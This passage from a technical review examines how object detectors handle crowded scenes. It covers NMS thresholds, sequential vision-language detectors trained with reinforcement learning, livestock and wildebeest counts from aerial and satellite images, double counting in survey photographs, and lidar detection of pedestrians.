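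### Car parks and shop shelves

A scene with many objects can fill the slots without making NMS difficult. CARPK, from 2017, contains 1,448 drone photographs of car parks, with about 62 labelled cars per image and fewer than 200 in the fullest. Parked cars rarely hide one another when seen from above.

Their boxes also overlap little. For example, cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide might be parked side by side with their centres 2.5 metres apart. If the rows line up with the edges of the image, the boxes do not overlap. If the car park is at 45 degrees to the image, each upright box becomes a square about 4.5 metres wide, and neighbouring boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.22. This is well below the usual NMS limit of 0.5, so a detector that uses NMS can keep both cars. A DETR with 100 slots, however, will run out of slots in the images with more than 100 objects.

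Yang and colleagues tested their detector on nine outside test sets, including CARPK, without training it further on any of them. Its average score across the nine was 80.6, compared with 75.5 for the strongest competing method. CARPK can be used to test whether a detector copes with unfamiliar car parks, but not whether choosing between 300, 600 and 800 slots helps, because every image contains fewer than 300 cars.

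The SKU-110K dataset, from 2019, contains images of products on shop shelves, with an average of about 147 objects per image. Its labels treat all products as one class. A detector with 100 slots can find at most 68% of the products in an average image. A detector with 300 slots has enough for that image, but the close spacing remains a problem.

The products often stand edge to edge, so correct boxes hardly overlap. But a detector may also place a box across the right half of one bottle and the left half of the next. If the bottles are the same width, this box has an IoU of one third with each correct box, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 keeps all three, including the false positive in the middle. In a row of ten bottles, this can happen between each of the nine neighbouring pairs.

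A stricter NMS limit of 0.3 would remove the middle box if it scored lower than one of its neighbours, and would keep the correct boxes because they barely touch. If the middle box scored highest, the same limit would delete both correct boxes and leave one box for two bottles. A limit of 0.3 also works badly on CrowdHuman, where it deletes the boxes of people standing partly behind others.

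## Detectors that write out boxes one after another

A sequential detector has no fixed set of query slots, so in principle the same model can report three objects or three thousand. But it may stop after 80 of 200 objects, or repeat the same box until it reaches its length limit. Reinforcement learning has greatly reduced both errors since 2025, but the improved detectors' results vary widely between tests of crowded scenes.

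### Boxes as tokens

Pix2Seq was built only for detection, but many of its successors start from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The user types a request such as "detect pigeon, person, truck" and the model writes the boxes for each name. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025) built Rex-Omni this way from a vision-language model with three billion parameters, as described in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*.

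Rex-Omni divides the width and the height of an image into 1,000 steps each, and 1,000 tokens in its vocabulary stand for these steps. As in Pix2Seq, four tokens give the edges of a box, here in the order left, top, right and bottom. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, a person who spans pixels 64 to 124 across and 120 to 300 down becomes the tokens 100, 250, 194 and 625. The model writes all the boxes for one class name together, ordered by their left edges.

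Other models write each position in ordinary digits, which takes about 15 tokens per box with separators, so the difference grows with the number of objects. On 100 images from Dense200, a test set described below, Rex-Omni wrote an average of 439 tokens for 87 boxes, while SEED1.5-VL, which uses digits, wrote 5,446 tokens for 73 boxes. At 15 tokens per box, those 73 boxes would take only about 1,100 tokens, so SEED1.5-VL must also have written a lot of other text.

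The model assigns a probability to the whole list by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p(list) = Π p(token t | image, request, tokens 1 to t − 1)

The earlier tokens include any mistakes the model has already made.

### Why training on correct lists is not enough

In the usual form of training, called teacher forcing, the model receives the image and the correct list up to some point, and learns to predict the next correct token. In use, it continues from its own output. A correct list contains every object once, so the model is never trained to continue from a list that contains a duplicate. It also never has to choose how many boxes to write during training, because the correct list fixes the number.

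A single duplicate can then start a loop. In *WinARDet*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Rex-Omni on aerial images from RSDense, a test with 200 to 2,000 objects per image. Over the first 400 boxes, the share of repeats rose from about 10% to nearly 100%, and the rate at which the model found new objects fell from about 16% to almost nothing, so most of the later boxes were useless.

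They also measured attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention to the model's own earlier coordinates rose sharply as the loop began. They suggest that these coordinates crowd out the information the model needs to find new objects, and that each repeated box strengthens the effect. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't settle the cause, because a list full of repeats might attract more attention whatever started the loop.

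Position errors have a different cause. The training loss for a coordinate is −log p(correct token), which doesn't depend on how far the wrong tokens are from the correct one. Suppose the correct left edge is at step 33 and the model gives that token a probability of 40%. The loss is the same whether the other 60% falls on step 34, which would hardly move the box, or on step 900, on the other side of the image. Conventional detectors train with losses that grow with the size of the error.

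A model is more likely to stop too early when the list of boxes is long. If it had a constant 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping after each box, it would get past seven boxes 97% of the time, but past 200 boxes only 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real models don't have a constant chance of stopping, but the calculation shows why an error that hardly matters on COCO can ruin the result for a crowd.

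Pix2Seq handles the stopping problem by blocking the end token and training the model to mark surplus boxes as noise. Chaybouti and colleagues object that the output length then no longer adapts to the number of objects.

### Rex-Omni before and after reinforcement learning

Jiang and colleagues first trained Rex-Omni on correct lists for 22 million images. They then used 66,000 of these examples for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own lists and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. Their method, GRPO, generates eight answers for each request and compares them with one another:

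advantage of answer i = (reward i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely. For boxes, the reward resembles an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A duplicate box lowers precision, which lowers the reward.

Jiang and colleagues tested the result on VisDrone's test images, whose objects average about 31 by 32 pixels, and on Dense200, a set of 200 images they collected. Dense200 averages 91.2 boxes per image, and the boxes average about 67 by 65 pixels. The team reports F1 instead of AP because sequential detectors often lack reliable confidence scores. For conventional detectors such as Grounding DINO, which accepts class names as text, they chose a confidence threshold.

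| | Dense200, IoU 0.5 | Dense200, IoU 0.95 | VisDrone, IoU 0.5 | VisDrone, IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 36.9 | 19.7 | 55.2 | 3.9 |
| SEED1.5-VL | 76.9 | 5.3 | 55.9 | 0.6 |
| Rex-Omni, correct lists only | 60.2 | 10.6 | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| Rex-Omni, after reinforcement learning | 78.4 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 1.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised Rex-Omni's score by 18.2 points on Dense200 and 6.0 on VisDrone at the usual IoU of 0.5. Because VisDrone is also among Rex-Omni's training datasets, comparing the versions with and without reinforcement learning is more reliable than comparing Rex-Omni with other models.

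On VisDrone, nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning came from ending loops, in which the model writes the same box over and over. Jiang and colleagues looked for lists that repeated the same coordinates at least ten times in a row and had more than twice as many boxes as there were objects. Deleting the repeats removed 15.3% of the boxes from the version trained only on correct lists and raised its F1 from 55.6 to 62.3. The version with reinforcement learning reached 62.1 after the same procedure. Nobody could use this filter on a new image, because it requires the true number of objects.

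On Dense200, the earlier version made a different error. In 20.5% of its outputs, it drew one box around more than 95% of the image, merging all the objects into one. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 3.5%. Excluding those outputs narrowed the gap between the two versions from 19 points to 7.

The positions of the boxes did not improve, and F1 at an IoU of 0.95 fell slightly on both test sets. Part of the difficulty is the size of the steps between coordinate tokens. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, one step is 1.9 pixels, and a box 31 pixels wide shifted sideways by one step has an IoU of only 0.88. But Grounding DINO, which doesn't write coordinate tokens, also scores only 3.9 on VisDrone, so the small size of the objects must account for much of the problem.

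Rex-Omni's counts are still inaccurate. In another experiment, the model received one example box for each class and had to find the other objects of that class. Its average counting error on Dense200 fell from 50.9 objects to 20.1 after reinforcement learning. T-Rex2, a conventional detector designed for example boxes, had an error of 6.5 and an F1 of 93.9, compared with 79.5 for Rex-Omni.

Long lists of boxes also take longer to write. On one A100 graphics card, Rex-Omni took less than two seconds to write up to 29 boxes and more than 16 seconds to write about 410.

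### A reward for finding everyone

Falcon Perception-HD, which Chaybouti and colleagues presented in August 2026, is a smaller sequential detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, for much more crowded scenes. For each object it writes the centre of the box and then its size, and a separate part of the network draws the object's outline. The original Falcon Perception could report several hundred objects in an image, but it missed many others and sometimes stopped listing objects far too soon.

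The dense training set has only about 2,500 images, chosen with the aim of showing 200 or more objects in each. People corrected the model-drawn outlines. Another 11,000 examples train the model to follow difficult descriptions, and GPT-5 selected their labels from Falcon Perception's own answers.

The reward pairs boxes with labelled objects one to one, as DETR does in training, and accepts pairs with an IoU above 0.5. It then counts the errors:

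reward = −(missed objects + 0.3 × false positives)

In an image of 200 objects, an answer that stops early with 80 correct boxes misses 120 objects and scores −120. An answer with 180 correct boxes and 40 duplicates misses 20 objects and scores −(20 + 0.3 × 40) = −32. The longer answer scores much higher despite its 40 duplicates.

At first, this could teach the model to write duplicates. If four of eight answers earn −120 and four earn −32, the mean is −76 and the longer answers, including their duplicates, get an advantage of +1. The advantage changes as the model improves. Once the model finds 180 objects in all eight answers, those without duplicates earn −20 and those with 40 duplicates still earn −32. If there are four of each, the answers with duplicates get an advantage of −1, and training makes them less likely.

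The weight of 0.3 also determines when an uncertain box is worth writing. A box with probability p of finding a new object changes the expected reward by p − 0.3 × (1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 23%. With equal weights for both kinds of error, the break-even point would be 50%. Chaybouti and colleagues chose the lower weight because their model tended to write too few boxes, and heavier penalties for false positives worked less well. An application in which false alarms do serious harm might need a different weight.

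Chaybouti and colleagues also had to change GRPO, which normally divides each answer's contribution to training by its length. With equal advantages, a token in an answer of 80 boxes then counts 2.75 times as much as one in an answer of 220, which discourages long lists. They divide by a fixed number instead. In a comparison of two otherwise identical training runs, this raised F1 on images with more than 300 objects from 61.2 to 69.8, but the standard method was slightly better on images with 50 to 300 objects.

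Their main test is PBench, which includes a dense group of images with up to 500 objects of the requested kind. These are the F1 scores for the outlines, grouped by the number of labelled objects:

| Objects | Falcon Perception | Falcon Perception-HD |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| 20–50 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| 50–100 | 78.7 | 81.2 |
| 100–200 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| 200–300 | 67.4 | 79.5 |
| More than 300 | 55.9 | 77.3 |

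The gain stays below three points with up to 100 objects and reaches 21 points with more than 300. Comparisons between rows are less reliable, because PBench uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 for its dense group and an average over stricter thresholds for the others. This difference probably explains much of the jump above 50 objects.

### What the data and the reward each contributed

The new training images could have produced these gains without any reward. To check, Chaybouti and colleagues trained the original model on the same data in the ordinary way, with correct lists. Both versions of Falcon Perception normally clean up their output by dropping repeated centres and applying NMS. The table gives results on PBench's dense images with and without these two steps.

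| Training | F1 with clean-up | F1 without clean-up | Outlines per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 64.9 | 182 | 39.6 |
| New data, correct lists | 77.3 | 62.5 | 248 | 55.8 |
| New data, reinforcement learning | 80.5 | 78.8 | 156 | 33.6 |

With a clean-up step that drops repeated centres, ordinary training on the new data gives 5.4 of the 8.6 points. Reinforcement learning matters most without this step. The model trained on correct lists wrote 59% more outlines than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but scored lower. Without clean-up, 46.4% of its outlines on PBench were redundant, compared with 35.1% for the original model and 3.2% after reinforcement learning.

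"Redundant" here means that NMS with an overlap threshold of 0.5 would delete the box. This is a reasonable measure of repetition, but it can count a correct box as a duplicate when two real objects overlap. It also misses false positives that stand alone, so a detector with a low redundancy rate may still predict too many boxes.

Chaybouti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small model in the style of Pix2Seq, which they trained from scratch. On VisDrone's validation images, the version trained on correct lists never produced the end token. Its F1 was 21.2, or 44.3 after NMS. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 60.6, and NMS added only 0.2. The starting model was very weak, so the size of the gain is poor evidence of what better detectors would gain. But the method evidently doesn't depend on Falcon Perception's design.

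The reinforcement learning stage also made the model report objects that were not there, because every image in that stage contained the requested object and "object found" was always the right way to begin. Someone monitoring an empty platform for people could therefore get a list of boxes. On a test that includes requests for absent objects, the model's score for recognising their absence, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 59.6 to 38.8. Excluding that first decision from the training signal raised the score to 62.2.

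### Two dense tests with different winners

*LocateAnything* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitor to Falcon Perception-HD that uses no reinforcement learning. The detector has three billion parameters and was trained on 138 million requests, then in a second stage with more images of many objects. Chaybouti and colleagues compared it with Rex-Omni and their own models on two dense tests, this time using boxes because Rex-Omni and the *LocateAnything* detector don't draw outlines. For PBench, the table gives the better score where they report results both with and without NMS.

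| Detector | Box F1 on Dense200 | Box F1 on PBench's dense images |
|---|---|---|
| LocateAnything | 74.0 | 36.6 |
| Rex-Omni | 78.4 | 37.4 |
| Falcon Perception | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Falcon Perception-HD | 78.1 | 73.9 |

On PBench, Falcon Perception-HD scores almost twice as high as Rex-Omni. On Dense200 the two are practically level, and LocateAnything is four points behind. Falcon Perception-HD does best on PBench, which its researchers took from their earlier work on Falcon Perception, and Rex-Omni does best on Dense200, which comes from its own developers.

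PBench's higher density may explain part of the difference, since some of its images have five times as many objects as the Dense200 average. Image style, request wording and the way the labels define an object could also contribute. Reinforcement learning on counts explains little of the difference, because the original Falcon Perception already led Rex-Omni by about 30 points on PBench, and Rex-Omni had itself gone through reinforcement learning. A dense test from a team with no detector in the comparison would give a better idea of which model to choose.

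General vision-language models do much worse on these tests than on ordinary photographs. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from 2025, has an F1 of 62.8 on COCO but 42.8 on VisDrone and 13.5 on Dense200. An earlier test, *VisualOverload* (2025), uses questions about crowded paintings. A model can answer these without drawing any boxes, so a good score does not show that it can mark every person in a crowd.

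### Writing a whole box at once

LocateAnything is faster than Rex-Omni because it predicts all four coordinates of a box in one step instead of four. It still writes the boxes in order, and each new box depends on the earlier ones. On one H100 graphics card, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 12.7 boxes per second for LocateAnything and 5.0 for Rex-Omni. Jiang and colleagues' own timing for Rex-Omni works out at about 25 boxes per second on their fullest images. The two teams used different images and hardware. Processing an image also takes a fixed amount of time, which lowers the number of boxes per second more when there are few boxes, so neither team's speeds hold for every scene.

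When objects stand in regular rows, like products on a shop shelf, a model that predicts a box's coordinates together may be uncertain between two neighbours and place the box between them. To catch this error, LocateAnything discards a box and writes it again one token at a time if the most likely value for a coordinate has a probability below 0.7 and the five most likely values span more than 80 of the 1,000 steps.

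Suppose two bottles have their left edges at steps 300 and 400. If the model rates both positions as likely, its likely values span about 100 steps and the check works. If the edges are only 50 steps apart, the values may span too little to trigger it. The check could therefore miss errors among the smallest and most tightly packed objects.

LocateAnything places boxes more precisely than Rex-Omni. On Dense200, it scores 18.5 at an IoU of 0.95, compared with Rex-Omni's 10.3, although it trails by more than four points at an IoU of 0.5. On VisDrone, it leads at both thresholds, scoring 63.0 to Rex-Omni's 61.6 at an IoU of 0.5.

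### Giving the model a shorter history

Wang, Kuang and colleagues try to reduce repetition by limiting the model's access to its earlier output. Their method, which turns an existing sequential detector into a WinARDet, divides the list into windows of 300 tokens. The model has access to the full current window, but a small network compresses each finished window to 20 tokens. Twelve of these are exact copies of tokens from the window's two ends, and the other eight summarise the rest.

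For a list of 3,000 tokens, or roughly 600 boxes, an ordinary sequential detector has up to 3,000 earlier tokens in view at the end. With the compressed windows it has nine summaries of 20 tokens and at most 300 tokens from the current window, 480 in all. One might expect more duplicates from a model that no longer sees exactly where its earlier boxes are. The opposite happened when Wang, Kuang and colleagues trained Rex-Omni and LocateAnything on aerial images with and without the method:

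| Detector | Test | Redundant boxes | Box F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex-Omni, full history | RSDense | 35.5% | 32.2 |
| Rex-Omni, compressed windows | RSDense | 13.0% | 39.4 |
| LocateAnything, full history | RSDense | 14.9% | 26.2 |
| LocateAnything, compressed windows | RSDense | 2.1% | 27.5 |
| LocateAnything, as released | PBench, dense | 28.5% | 35.9 |
| Falcon Perception-HD | PBench, dense | 0.4% | 73.9 |

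The drop in repetition supports their explanation that the loop occurs when the model's own coordinates come to dominate its output. The rates for RSDense and PBench are not directly comparable because the two tests use different images and the detectors in the first four rows had new training.

Removing duplicate boxes sometimes improves detection only slightly. Compressed windows removed most of LocateAnything's redundant boxes on RSDense but raised its F1 by only 1.4 points. On PBench, NMS raised its F1 by 0.7 points, although more than a quarter of its boxes were redundant. Most of its remaining errors must be missed objects and boxes that match no object, which removing duplicates can't correct.

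## Herds, flocks and shoals

Detectors sometimes score higher on crowded images than on sparse ones. Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Why Domain Matters*, trained a small YOLO detector on underwater photographs of four kinds of animal, including sea urchins, starfish and scallops. They then scored the sparse and the crowded test images separately:

| | Sparse images | Crowded images |
|---|---|---|
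| AP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over classes | 79.6% | 87.3% |
| Precision | 76.2% | 84.9% |
| Recall | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| False positives per labelled animal | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The first three measures are about eight points higher in the crowded images, even though Wille and colleagues report that missed animals were more likely in crowded scenes. Their explanation is that each miss lowers the scores more when few animals are present. For example, missing one of two animals gives a recall of 50%, while missing ten of 40 gives 75%.

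This would explain the conflict if Wille and colleagues counted misses per image, but they count them per animal, and that rate should equal 1 minus recall. The two results must therefore come from different calculations. The error rates use a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, whereas YOLO's software normally reports recall at the threshold with the best F1 score and averages it over the classes. For example, if the detector finds 90 of 100 urchins and one of five scallops, recall is 87% over all the animals but 55% as an average of the two classes. The sparse test images contain only 48 scallops, so missing a few can noticeably lower the average.

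False positives can explain the gap in precision. If r is recall and f is the number of false positives per labelled animal, then

precision = r / (r + f)

At a recall of 0.8 in both groups, the false-positive rates in the table give a precision of 81% for sparse images and 91% for crowded ones. Sparse images have more empty seabed per animal, so there are more places where the detector can mistake a rock for an urchin. Wille and colleagues also suggest that neighbouring animals provide helpful context and that each crowded image contains more training examples. They did not test these explanations separately.

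The study's definition of "crowded" is also broad. An image qualifies if it has at least 12 objects, if objects cover more than 40% of it, or if their boxes overlap by more than a set amount, so a single starfish filling half the image counts as crowded. Large animals were easier to find than small ones, and the comparison doesn't correct for size. The result applies to one small detector and four classes, and gives little indication of how detectors handle a dense shoal of fish.

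### Pasting fish into training images

Wille and colleagues trained their detector on crowded images as well as sparse ones. Many fish datasets lack this mix. DeepFish, a collection of underwater photographs from Australia, mostly shows one or two fish at a time, and many of its images have none.

Wiesler and Baxley (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Improving Dense Object Detection in Underwater Image Data*, made 500 extra training images by cutting fish out of DeepFish photographs and pasting them into others. Their program works as follows:

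1. Draw the number of groups from a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, and place the centre of each group at random.
2. Choose the number of fish in each group and vary their sizes around a typical value.
3. Start each fish at a random position near its group's centre, then adjust the position step by step. A "temperature" that falls by 5% per step controls how far from the centre a fish may end up.

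Early fish can land far from the centre and later ones end up closer, so the images contain both tight groups and stragglers.

Wiesler and Baxley hand-labelled 50 images from a live underwater camera in the Florida Keys to test the result. On average, a detector trained only on DeepFish drew fewer than a quarter as many boxes as there were labelled fish. Training with the pasted images as well raised this to nearly half. These figures count false positives as fish found. The boxes also fitted the labelled fish better, which suggests that many of the extra detections were real, but the size of the gain is uncertain without a count of false positives.

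The experiment also lacks a version with 500 extra images of scattered fish. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from crowding and how much from having more fish against more backgrounds.

Copies of a giraffe were enough to test whether DETR could report 24 objects, but copies used for training should resemble the animals in a real shoal. Some of Wiesler and Baxley's pasted fish have an unnatural yellow-green tint. Fish cut from different photographs also differ in light, haze and blur, and random placement doesn't reproduce the common direction and regular spacing of fish swimming together. The cut-outs can't add new species either. The detector sometimes missed the sharks and barracuda in the Florida images, and it still failed in the most tightly packed parts of the shoals.

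### A point on each animal

Most observers counting animals from aircraft become inaccurate once a group has 15 or more, according to *From crowd to herd counting* (Delplanque, Foucher and colleagues, 2023). Survey crews therefore photograph large herds and count the animals afterwards, which is slow. For one reserve in Uganda, four people needed six weeks to go through 24,000 images.

Delplanque and colleagues developed HerdNet, a detector that marks each animal with a point instead of a box. They used 914 photographs from a 2019 survey of the Ennedi reserve in Chad, taken at an angle from a plane about 100 metres above the ground. Each image has 24 megapixels. With typical cameras at this height, one pixel covers 3 to 4 centimetres of ground near the aircraft and 6 to 8 centimetres at the far side of the counting area. An expert placed 22,807 points on camels, donkeys, sheep and goats,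 an average of 25 per image.

A point is quicker to label than a box, and the annotator doesn't have to guess the outline of an animal partly hidden by others. Points also avoid the problem of overlapping boxes, because two sheep standing flank to flank have different centres even when their boxes largely coincide.

HerdNet learns to produce a map with a peak at each animal. The target value depends on the distance D to the nearest animal, measured in map pixels:

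value = 1 / (1 + D^(0.02D + 0.75))

HerdNet's map has a value of 1 at an animal's centre, 0.5 one map pixel away and 0.37 two map pixels away. If two animals are four map pixels apart, the map has two peaks of 1 with a dip to 0.37 between them. HerdNet outputs a point at each pixel that has the highest value in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, if that value is at least 0.3 times the highest peak. The map has half the resolution of the photograph, so this rule can separate centres about four image pixels apart.

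Delplanque and colleagues compared this with a density map, a common method for counting human crowds. The map spreads each animal into a blob whose values add up to one, so the sum over the map gives the count. Their blobs had a standard deviation of five map pixels, so two equal blobs merge into a single peak when their centres are less than ten pixels apart. The sum can still be two, but the map no longer shows where each animal is.

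The third method was a Faster R-CNN with an NMS limit of 0.5. These are the results on 173 test images with 4,571 animals:

| | Faster R-CNN | Density map | HerdNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.5% | not applicable | 70.2% |
| Precision | 39.4% | not applicable | 77.5% |
| Average error per image, in animals | 15.2 | 15.9 | 6.1 |
| Error in the total | +51.2% | +7.6% | −9.4% |

To count as correct, a HerdNet point had to be within five pixels of the labelled point, while a Faster R-CNN box needed an IoU of only 0.3 with the labelled box. For a box 40 pixels wide, an IoU of 0.3 allows a sideways error of about 21 pixels, so HerdNet's better score doesn't come from an easier matching rule. HerdNet also had higher precision than Faster R-CNN at every level of spacing between animals, with about the same recall.

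The comparison was still somewhat unfair to Faster R-CNN, because Delplanque and colleagues trained it on square boxes estimated from the points. Square boxes around long, narrow animals overlap more than tight boxes would, so a detector trained on hand-drawn boxes might have done better.

### Correct totals from wrong detections

HerdNet's total was only 9.4% too low, although it missed nearly 30% of the animals. Its recall and precision explain why. The number of true positives is recall times the true number of animals, and also precision times the reported number. Therefore

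reported number / true number = recall / precision

HerdNet had a recall of 70.2% and a precision of 77.5%, so its total was 90.6% of the true count (70.2 / 77.5). It missed about 1,360 animals and reported about 930 false ones, which offset most of the misses in the total. A detector with 50% recall and 50% precision would get the total right while missing half the herd.

On the 122 validation images, which average 19 animals each, the density map's total was within 0.2% of the true number, but its average error per image was 12.3 animals. On the test images, it tended to undercount large herds and overcount very small groups. A ranger who relied on its total would have a good estimate of the livestock in the reserve but a poor idea of where the large herds were.

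A change in training can also turn an overcount into an undercount. After its first round of training, HerdNet overcounted the animals in the validation images by 65.5%. Delplanque and colleagues then retrained it with background areas that it had mistaken for animals. Precision rose from 43.5% to 75.4%, recall fell from 72.1% to 64.4%, and the overcount became a 14.6% undercount.

Low error rates for other species need the same check. *Counting animals in aerial images with a crowd counting model* (2022) reports an error rate of 0.8% for penguins, which nest close together, and better performance than Faster R-CNN. If that rate is the error in the total count, misses and false detections could still be cancelling each other out.

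### Wildebeest seen from space

*Deep learning enables satellite-based monitoring of large populations of terrestrial mammals* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used satellite images of the Serengeti-Mara ecosystem in Kenya and Tanzania in which each pixel covers 38 to 50 centimetres. A wildebeest in these images is three to four pixels long and one to three wide. Shifting a box of three by two pixels by one pixel sideways and one pixel up lowers the IoU to 0.2, so the usual box-matching rule does not work for animals this small.

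One wildebeest detector classifies every pixel as wildebeest or background, using the average of ten networks. Animals standing close together form a single clump of wildebeest pixels. K-means clustering then divides the clump into a chosen number of compact groups, each counted as one animal, so the chosen number determines the count. If that number depends on the size of the clump, two animals that share pixels can be counted as one.

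The test set had 2,700 small image squares containing 11,594 animals, or about four per square, while the training squares averaged 49. Precision was 87.9% and recall was 81.9%. The detector missed about 2,100 animals and made about 1,300 false detections, so its total was nearly 7% too low. Four experts labelled the animals by majority vote, using images of the same places on other dates to rule out bushes and termite mounds. The test therefore compares the detector with what people can see in the images, not with the number of animals on the ground.

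Count bias also varied between places and years. Wu, Zhang and colleagues left one year's images out of training at a time and tested on them:

| Images left out of training | Precision | Recall | Error in the total implied by these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, with the finest resolution | 90.8% | 95.6% | +5% |
| 2020, from a new area and with the coarsest resolution | 97.0% | 60.7% | −37% |

*AI-based satellite survey offers independent assessment of migratory wildebeest numbers* (Duporge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted wildebeest in satellite images covering more than 4,000 square kilometres, with pixels of 33 to 60 centimetres. For August 2023, the pixel-based method counted 502,917 animals and a YOLO detector, which draws boxes, counted 533,137. The widely cited estimate from aircraft surveys is 1.3 million.

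Detector errors of the measured size cannot explain the difference. In 2023 the pixel-based method had a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 83.8%, so its false detections and misses nearly cancelled. YOLO had a precision of 74.3% and a recall of 80.2%, which implies an overcount of about 8%. Correcting each count for these errors, by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall, gives about 499,000 animals for the pixel-based method and 494,000 for YOLO. If the imaged area had held 1.3 million animals, the pixel-based method would have found only about a third of them.

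But recall covers only animals that people could label in the images, so it leaves out those under trees or outside the imaged area. Duporge and colleagues think these are unlikely to number half a million. GPS collars and ground observations indicated that the images covered the main herds, according to AIhub's *The great wildebeest migration seen from space* (2025). The count may even be too high, because it includes zebras and possibly eland (a large antelope), which look like wildebeest at this resolution.

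The team's figures for the previous year show how much the timing matters. The pixel-based method counted 324,202 animals on 6 August 2022 and 502,917 on 28 August 2023, in a slightly smaller area. The population can hardly have grown by 55% in a year, since a wildebeest cow bears only one calf at a time. A large part of the herds was probably outside the 2022 images, and a smaller part may have been outside the 2023 images. According to AIhub, the team expected smaller herds earlier in the month.

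The aircraft figure is also uncertain. The 2023 survey took place in the wet season, in the south of the Serengeti. The crew flew lines 2.5 kilometres apart and multiplied the density in their photographs by an area of 4,782 square kilometres. The estimate could be too low if the herds bunched between the lines, or too high if they bunched directly under them. People also make large errors when they count from the air. *Above and beyond the helicopter* (Allin, 2025) cites earlier studies in which accuracy ranged from 46% to 109%.

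Tomma (2025) reports in *Have half of wildebeests in the Serengeti disappeared?* that biologists were sceptical of the satellite count because it may have missed part of the population and had not been validated against ground counts. Duporge and colleagues themselves call for satellite and aircraft surveys of the same herds at the same time. Until someone does this, the difference between the two figures is poor evidence of a decline, because they describe different seasons and places.

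### Animals photographed twice

Even a perfect detector counts an animal twice if it appears in two photographs. Survey cameras often take pictures at fixed intervals, with some overlap so that no ground goes unseen. If each photograph covers a length L along the flight path, the aircraft flies at speed v and the interval is t, then each piece of ground appears on average in

L / (v × t)

photographs. Suppose L is 150 metres and the interval is two seconds. At 50 metres per second, each piece of ground appears 1.5 times, so adding up the counts from all photographs gives a total 50% too high. A headwind that slows the plane to 40 metres per second raises the figure to almost 1.9. Above 75 metres per second, the photographs no longer overlap and the survey leaves gaps. A single correction factor therefore doesn't work for a whole survey.

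Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting*, tried to remove the overlap between successive photographs automatically. Their images come from a 2023 antelope survey in South Sudan that took about 250,000 photographs along its flight lines. Two rods on the aircraft's wing strut mark the edges of the counting strip, and only animals inside it are counted. One network finds the rods in each photograph. Another matches the landscape in successive photographs and calculates where the previous strip lies in the new image. The software then keeps only the detections whose centres are inside the current strip and outside the area covered by the previous one.

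The matching network handled 97.9% of image pairs correctly. Savanna is difficult to match because grass, shrubs and scattered trees look much the same everywhere. In almost all the failures, the network found no acceptable overlap. At the same error rate, a survey of 250,000 photographs would have about 5,000 faulty pairs. If the software excludes nothing from a faulty pair, it counts every animal in the overlap twice, which matters most when the pair shows a large herd. Antelopes can also run from one part of the strip to another in the two seconds between photographs.

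The detector itself also counted too many animals. Xu and colleagues tested it on 3,047 image crops of 512 by 512 pixels, cut from photographs of 33 and 60 megapixels. Compared with human labels, it counted an average of 0.44 animals too many per crop, versus 0.60 for a standard YOLO detector. Its average error regardless of direction was 0.59, so overcounts added about 0.52 animals per crop and undercounts removed about 0.08. Excluding overlaps between photographs doesn't correct these errors. The researchers tested the strip, overlap and detection steps separately, so the combined effect on a population estimate is unknown.

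Satellite images reduce double counting because one image covers a much larger area at the same moment.

### Decisions based on biased counts

Reserve managers use counts to decide how many animals to remove or reintroduce and to judge how many the land can support, according to Allin. An overcount can lead them to remove too many. For example, if a reserve has 10,000 antelopes and allows hunters to take 5% a year, a survey count of 15,000 would lead to a quota of 750 animals, or 7.5% of the real population.

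Both overcounts and undercounts of livestock in a protected area can harm people. Delplanque and colleagues consider overcounts especially undesirable because high numbers suggest that the authorities have failed to protect the reserve. If the limit is 4,000 sheep and goats and herders have 3,500, an overcount of 51% gives about 5,300, and the herders appear to be over the limit. If they have 4,300, an undercount of 9.4% gives about 3,900, and the reserve's managers miss the excess.

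A constant bias matters less for trends, since a count that is always 10% too low still rises and falls with the population. But a detector's bias can change with the satellite, season or landscape. With the errors from the two wildebeest tests on left-out years, a stable population of 100,000 would appear as about 63,000 in one survey and 105,000 in the other. To detect such a change in bias, people need to label a random sample of images from each new survey and recalculate recall and precision.

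## Crowded streets and automated driving

False detections can offset missed animals in a survey's total, but such errors don't cancel out in driving, because braking for a shadow doesn't protect a pedestrian the car failed to detect. The car also has to react within a fraction of a second, often to people a few metres away. Many automated cars carry sensors besides cameras, which change how crowding affects detection.

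### Merged pedestrians in lidar data

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Each pulse that hits a surface adds a point to a three-dimensional cloud, and a lidar detector draws its boxes in that cloud. If one pedestrian stands a metre behind another, their boxes may nearly coincide in a camera image but don't overlap in the cloud. The person behind may still have very few points, because the one in front blocks most of the pulses.

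Lidar detectors can merge neighbours in another way. *FSD V2* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of a "fully sparse" detector (unrelated to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software). Lidar points lie on the surface of an object and its centre is usually empty, so both versions first predict the centre's location from each point on the object. These predictions are called votes.

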